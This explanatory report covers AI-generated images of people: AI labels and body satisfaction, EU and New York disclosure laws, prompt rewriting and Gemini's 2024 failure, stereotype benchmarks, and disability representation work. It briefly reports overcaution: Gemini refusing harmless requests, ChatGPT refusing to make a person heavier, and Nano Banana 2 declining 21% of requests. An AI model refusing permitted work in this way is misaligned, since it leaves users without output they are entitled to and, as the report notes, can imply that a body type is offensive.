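One explanation is that a label corrects a viewer's belief about how the picture was made, but she still compares herself with what she sees. She may also think that other people will judge her by the same standard, whether or not the model is real. A label could backfire by drawing attention to the part of the body it mentions. The little evidence on AI-generated people fits this account. In the Instagram experiment described earlier, telling women that AI was involved did not prevent the fall in body satisfaction.

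Showing viewers an ordinary body worked better. Tiggemann and Anderberg randomly assigned 305 women aged 18 to 30 to see idealised Instagram pictures, unflattering pictures of the same women, or both side by side. Women who saw the pairs or only the unflattering pictures were less dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards than women who saw only the idealised ones. The benefit may therefore come from seeing an ordinary body rather than from learning that the idealised picture is misleading. Bould and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since photographs of larger women raised viewers' body satisfaction without any explanation.

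Advertisers can't copy this remedy exactly for generated people, because there is no original to show. A generator could draw a plainer version of the same invented woman, but the pair would not be evidence about real bodies. Mixing photographs of ordinary people into the same feed would be a closer equivalent.

### New duties to disclose synthetic people

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer image generators to put machine-readable marks in the pictures these generate, so that software can detect them. People who use a generator professionally must visibly disclose deep fakes. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

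Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Pictures that circulated before August don't need a mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that a late amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 but left most of the transparency duties in place.

The duty to show a visible label is narrower than the duty to add a hidden mark. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* explains that pictures need a visible label only if they are deep fakes, which the Act defines by their resemblance to existing people, objects, places, entities or events. An invented model who resembles nobody is a difficult case. But Reed Smith's *Always read the label* reports that the Commission reads the definition broadly and does not limit it to impersonation or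 malicious intent. A picture of a generated woman wearing a real shop's coat might count as a deep fake because the coat is an existing object.

New York's law on synthetic performers, signed in December 2025 and in force since June 2026, requires advertisers who know that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer to disclose it conspicuously. The law defines a synthetic performer as a digitally created figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which is small compared with the budget of a national campaign.

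Labelling rules address deception, not body ideals. Viewers who see an "AI-generated" label learn that the woman pictured does not exist, but not that her waist is unusually small. An advertiser can follow every such rule and still show only slim, young, non-disabled people.

Enforcement is also uncertain, given how many hidden marks and visible labels were missing from the social media posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues checked.

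### What an AI label changes in the viewer

A label may affect how people look at a face as well as what they say about it. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people AI-generated faces and photographs of real faces. Each face was unlabelled or labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and some labels were false. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements and the electrical activity at their scalps.

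They measured three responses in the brain signals:

- An early response linked to noticing something unexpected was larger for faces with a label, whether the label was true or false.
- A later response linked to reassessing what one is looking at was larger for faces with a false label than for faces with none.
- A sustained response linked to emotional engagement did not differ between any of the conditions.

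Participants also looked at labelled faces in more, shorter glances, but not for longer in total. Labels affected attention, and false ones seemed to make people reconsider the face, but labels did not change the measured emotional response. This is consistent with the finding that disclaimers don't protect body satisfaction. But the researchers did not ask participants how they felt about their own looks, and 30 people are too few to rule out a modest emotional effect.

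The choice of faces also limits the result. In a preliminary study, 169 people rated how AI-generated each face looked, and the researchers kept the faces that people classified consistently. Participants in the main study may therefore have been able to tell by looking that some labels were false. The generated faces came from older versions of Stable Diffusion, so the study does not show how people react to labels on the most realistic pictures.

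Mitrevska and colleagues cite research on disputed news in which people found unlabelled items more credible when other items carried a warning. If the same happens with pictures, labelling only some of the AI-generated images of women in a feed could make the unlabelled ones look more real. The researchers suggest labelling human-made pictures too.

### Rewriting the prompt behind the scenes

Developers can change the images generators produce by rebalancing the training data, correcting the reward scores used in preference tuning, or adding words to users' prompts. Adding words is cheapest because it doesn't require training a new model. If a user asks for "a teacher in a classroom", the system might add "a South Asian man in his fifties" to one request and "a Black woman in her thirties" to the next.

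Defaults meant to show a range of people can fail, as they did in Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users found that it drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War, and America's founding fathers as a racially varied group. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August.

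The failure does not show that varied defaults are a mistake. A prompt for a person walking a dog leaves the person's appearance open, while a prompt for a German soldier in 1943 mostly settles it. The system has to distinguish between these cases, which it cannot do by applying a single instruction to every prompt.

Developers' published policies cover weight and disability much less than race and gender. In its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o image generation, OpenAI reported tests of how varied the people in the images were in gender, race and skin colour. No major developer appears to have published a target for the range of body sizes its generator should draw by default, or for how often disabled people should appear.

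In March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote that ChatGPT had been refusing requests such as making a person in a picture heavier. She said these refusals had unintentionally implied that being heavier was offensive, and that OpenAI was changing its approach.

Microsoft has internally tested how a commercial image generator depicts disability. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) report in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* that two disability experts reviewed its pictures for 662 prompts covering ten types of disability. The pictures of people with dwarfism and of blind people had higher defect rates than the others. Before each new version, a developer could also run the 352 prompts that Lichtenberg and colleagues released and publish the results.

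### Requests that go against a stereotype

Poor defaults would matter less if users could easily override them. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,831 sets of three prompts. In one set, the neutral prompt is "a mover helping with relocation", the stereotypical version asks for a man, and the version that goes against the stereotype asks for a woman. The stereotypes came from collections people had written to test language models. The researchers used only the sets in which Qwen-Image, an open generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards the stereotype when given the neutral prompt.

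Qwen-Image made three pictures for each neutral prompt. The table groups the sets by how stereotypical those pictures were and shows how often the generator then followed the more specific prompts.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Followed a request for the stereotype | Followed a request against it |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |

When the default was strongest, 31% of the pictures requested to go against the stereotype showed it anyway. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man every time the researchers asked for a woman mover. Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar gap, reaching 59 percentage points where its own default was strongest.

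The gap grew mainly because requests for the stereotype became easier to satisfy. Among the sets where at least one neutral picture showed the stereotype, the success rate of requests against it stayed near 53%, however strong the default was. The success rates in the top row are probably low because some attributes are hard to draw or to recognise in a picture. Programs judged all these pictures. In a separate check of 100 sets, their ratings agreed fairly well with those of twelve people (r = 0.76 and 0.78).

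Newer commercial systems also had stereotyped defaults. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most stereotypical, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 on the neutral prompts and Qwen-Image averaged 3.39, even though the researchers chose the prompts based on Qwen-Image's weaknesses. GPT Image 2 also matched the neutral prompts in 99.6% of its pictures, so a generator can follow instructions and still use stereotypes for details the prompt leaves open. Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16 but returned no picture for 21% of requests, mostly those about race, religion or profession. The researchers did not test whether either commercial system follows requests that go against a stereotype.

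Dai and colleagues then tried to reduce Qwen-Image's stereotyped defaults by having a language model rewrite the neutral prompts. They scored the results with

S = 100 × average of [Y × (1 − b/5)]

Here b is a picture's stereotype rating from 0 to 5, and Y is 1 if the picture still matches the neutral prompt and 0 if it does not. A matching picture rated 2 for stereotypes scores 60 points. A picture of the wrong scene scores 0, so a method cannot score well by producing fair pictures of something else.

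| What the rewriting model knew | Score S |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 27.4 |
| Only that it should avoid stereotypes | 26.6 |
| A stereotype looked up in a database | 30.3 |
| The exact stereotype for that prompt | 36.0 |

A general instruction to avoid stereotypes made the pictures less stereotyped, but they matched the prompt less often, so it did not help. The lookup found the right stereotype for only 40% of prompts. When another program scored a sample of the pictures, even supplying the exact stereotype did not significantly improve S, so the gain in the last row is uncertain.

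If these results extend to bodies, a developer who instructs a rewriting model to "be diverse" should not expect it to vary weight or include disabled people unless the instructions mention them. IMPLICIT-Bench can't test this well because only 14 of its 1,831 sets concern physical appearance and only 18 concern disability. For the disability sets, the programs also usually could not identify which attribute a picture showed. A test based on visible features, such as a limb difference or a hearing aid, would be more useful.

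### Teaching users to recognise a stereotype

The person who writes the prompt also chooses which picture to publish, and Mack and colleagues tested whether a little teaching would change that choice. They asked 103 participants to imagine preparing a presentation about disabled people for work or school. Each participant saw ten pictures from DALL·E 3, eight of which contained a stereotype, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use each.

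The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read a human-written page explaining the four kinds of stereotype described earlier, one saw comments on each picture from the language model GPT-4o mini, one received both, and one received neither. All the participants then rated the same pictures again and could change their earlier answers.

The page made people less likely to say they would use the stereotyped pictures. The average rating of these pictures fell from 3.8 to 3.2 in the group that read only the page and from 4.2 to 3.6 in the group that also saw the comments. Reading the page lowered the odds of a higher rating by 46% compared with not reading it (p = 0.01). Two people who had given the highest rating to a picture of a blind person in a blindfold changed it to the lowest. Ratings of the pictures without stereotypes stayed about the same, so the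 page did not make people wary of every picture.

The page had a limited effect. After seeing it, people were on average only slightly unlikely to use a stereotyped picture, and their ratings of how well the pictures represented disabled people did not fall significantly more than other participants' did. Some noticed a stereotype but kept the picture anyway, while others changed their expectations. One disabled participant had doubted that someone with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, would wear a suit in public, then realised they had doubted it because they expected to see suffering.

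People who read the page also became less confident in their ability to judge such pictures, perhaps because they had learned how many mistakes they could make.

The automatic comments had no significant effect, and they were often wrong. The software missed the stereotype in 17 of the 40 pictures that contained one and wrongly flagged 2 of the 10 that did not. When it was wrong, participants changed their ratings to match its assessment more than half the time. A warning system that misses many stereotypes could therefore do harm, because users may assume that a picture without a warning contains no stereotype.

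Several features of the experiment may have exaggerated the benefit of the page. Participants rated the pictures again straight after reading it, with their earlier answers on screen, so some may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to. They also reported what they would do rather than making a real presentation. The effect might fade within a week, and someone with a deadline might ignore a page of advice.

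In a follow-up study where ten people wrote their own prompts, several noticed a stereotype but struggled to remove it, often because they did not know the right words. Mack and colleagues suggest that developers could offer example prompts, ask users follow-up questions, and show advice only when it is relevant. They add that interface warnings do not replace better training data and defaults.

### Disabled people choosing the pictures

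Thieme and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, worked with an organisation for people with visual impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. The researchers asked them to show what good pictures look like, not to criticise bad ones. Over three months, a project leader from each paid organisation followed these steps:

1. Choose about ten pictures that represent the community well and explain why.
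2. Arrange them into themes, such as work, education or family, as if for a magazine.
3. Discuss the themes with other members.
4. Collect about 400 pictures on those themes, explain why each one is good, and mark the people and objects that matter in it.
5. Rate about 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5. The pictures came from three generators, using prompts based on the community's own photographs.

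The explanations contain knowledge that an ordinary image caption would leave out. The leader from the organisation for people with visual impairments wanted a person's hands on the Braille device, because a picture of the device alone does not show how anyone uses it. One of the leaders from the short-stature groups rated a generated picture of a teacher low, partly because she looked like a child in uniform and partly because her stool would be easy to fall off. A program that checks only for a stool would not detect either problem.

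Members also disagreed. At a workshop in Kenya, some blind people from the city worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, though they saw that leaving rural people out would be unfair. The leader had not expected to find blind farmers, but met many on visits to the countryside and added farming as a theme. The two organisations for people with dwarfism preferred different terms, "people of short stature" in Kenya and "people with dwarfism" in the United States.

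The work was slow, with each leader committing three days a week for three months, or about 39 working days. That is roughly a day for every ten pictures in the collection, although the time also covered training, meetings and the ratings. The 400 pictures still can't represent everyone. For example, the American organisation has to consider about 400 types of dwarfism, which would leave one picture for each.

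Consent was difficult too. Members feared people would use their pictures for bullying, or that their own faces would appear in generated images. For group photographs, the leaders had to decide whether the owner could consent for everyone pictured. The Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments left out pictures of strangers, asked friends and relatives for permission, and arranged for schools and guardians to approve pictures of children. Adult members of the American organisation donated childhood photographs of themselves.

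These solutions deal with consent to collect a picture, but consent to its future uses is harder to manage. The project intended to make the collections openly available. Once other companies have copied a photograph and trained on it, its owner can't easily withdraw it. A condition such as dwarfism can also make someone easier to recognise. Organisations may reasonably ask for limits on use, but strict limits would discourage developers from using the pictures.

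Thieme and colleagues hope to use the collections to fine-tune models and to train programs that judge pictures as the communities would, but they have not yet shown that the collections improve a generator. To protect the leaders, they removed clearly offensive pictures before the rating task, so a judging program trained only on those ratings might not recognise the worst output. An experiment could fine-tune one copy of a generator on one of these collections and another copy on 400 ordinary stock photographs, then ask people from the community to rate the results without knowing which copy made them.

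### Can deliberate variety mislead?

Some critics call deliberate variety tokenism. A generator could put one wheelchair user at the edge of every office scene, which would improve the statistics on representation without changing what viewers think disabled people do. Similarly, the fashion industry's small number of plus-size models left the typical model's body almost unchanged.

This is a good argument against only counting faces. The three organisations asked for more, including pictures of a blind DJ, a politician of short stature and a blind shopkeeper arranging her own stock. In these pictures the disabled person is doing something and has a reason to be there besides representation. A developer could therefore measure what disabled people are doing in generated pictures as well as how often they appear.

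The right frequency for depicting visible disability is also lower than many people might guess. Suppose that 5% of people have a visible disability and a generator returns four pictures of one person each. If the generator matched that rate, about 19% of sets would include a visibly disabled person (1 − 0.95⁴). Including one in every set would make them 25% of the people shown, five times too high. Most sets from an accurate generator would include no visibly disabled people, so developers need to check thousands of pictures to judge its accuracy.

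Another objection is that showing disabled people unasked can mislead viewers. A company whose office has no lift might publish a generated picture of its team with a wheelchair user in it, and a disabled applicant might reasonably conclude that the office is accessible. The company could mislead applicants with a stock photograph too, but a generator that adds the wheelchair user by default could lead it to do so without thinking. A visible AI label would help, because the applicant's mistake is to think the scene is real. The company should also use photographs of its actual staff.

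Leaving disabled people out of office pictures also misleads viewers about who works in offices in general. Neither including them by default nor leaving them out is neutral, and which is less misleading depends on whether the picture illustrates an article about work or is presented as showing a particular workplace.

Even flattering pictures can be inaccurate. When the researchers asked the American leader whether AI could show people with dwarfism in a more accepting world, she was open to the idea but wanted some pictures to include the stares that people with dwarfism still get from strangers. A generator that showed only welcoming crowds and accessible buildings would leave out part of her community's experience.

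Hidden additions to a prompt also take a decision away from the user. A participant in Mack and colleagues' study suggested that the generator ask a question when a prompt is too general. Someone who wants a picture of "our team" could then say whether it should show real colleagues, and who they are. Many users would skip the question, so the developer would still have to choose a default for them.
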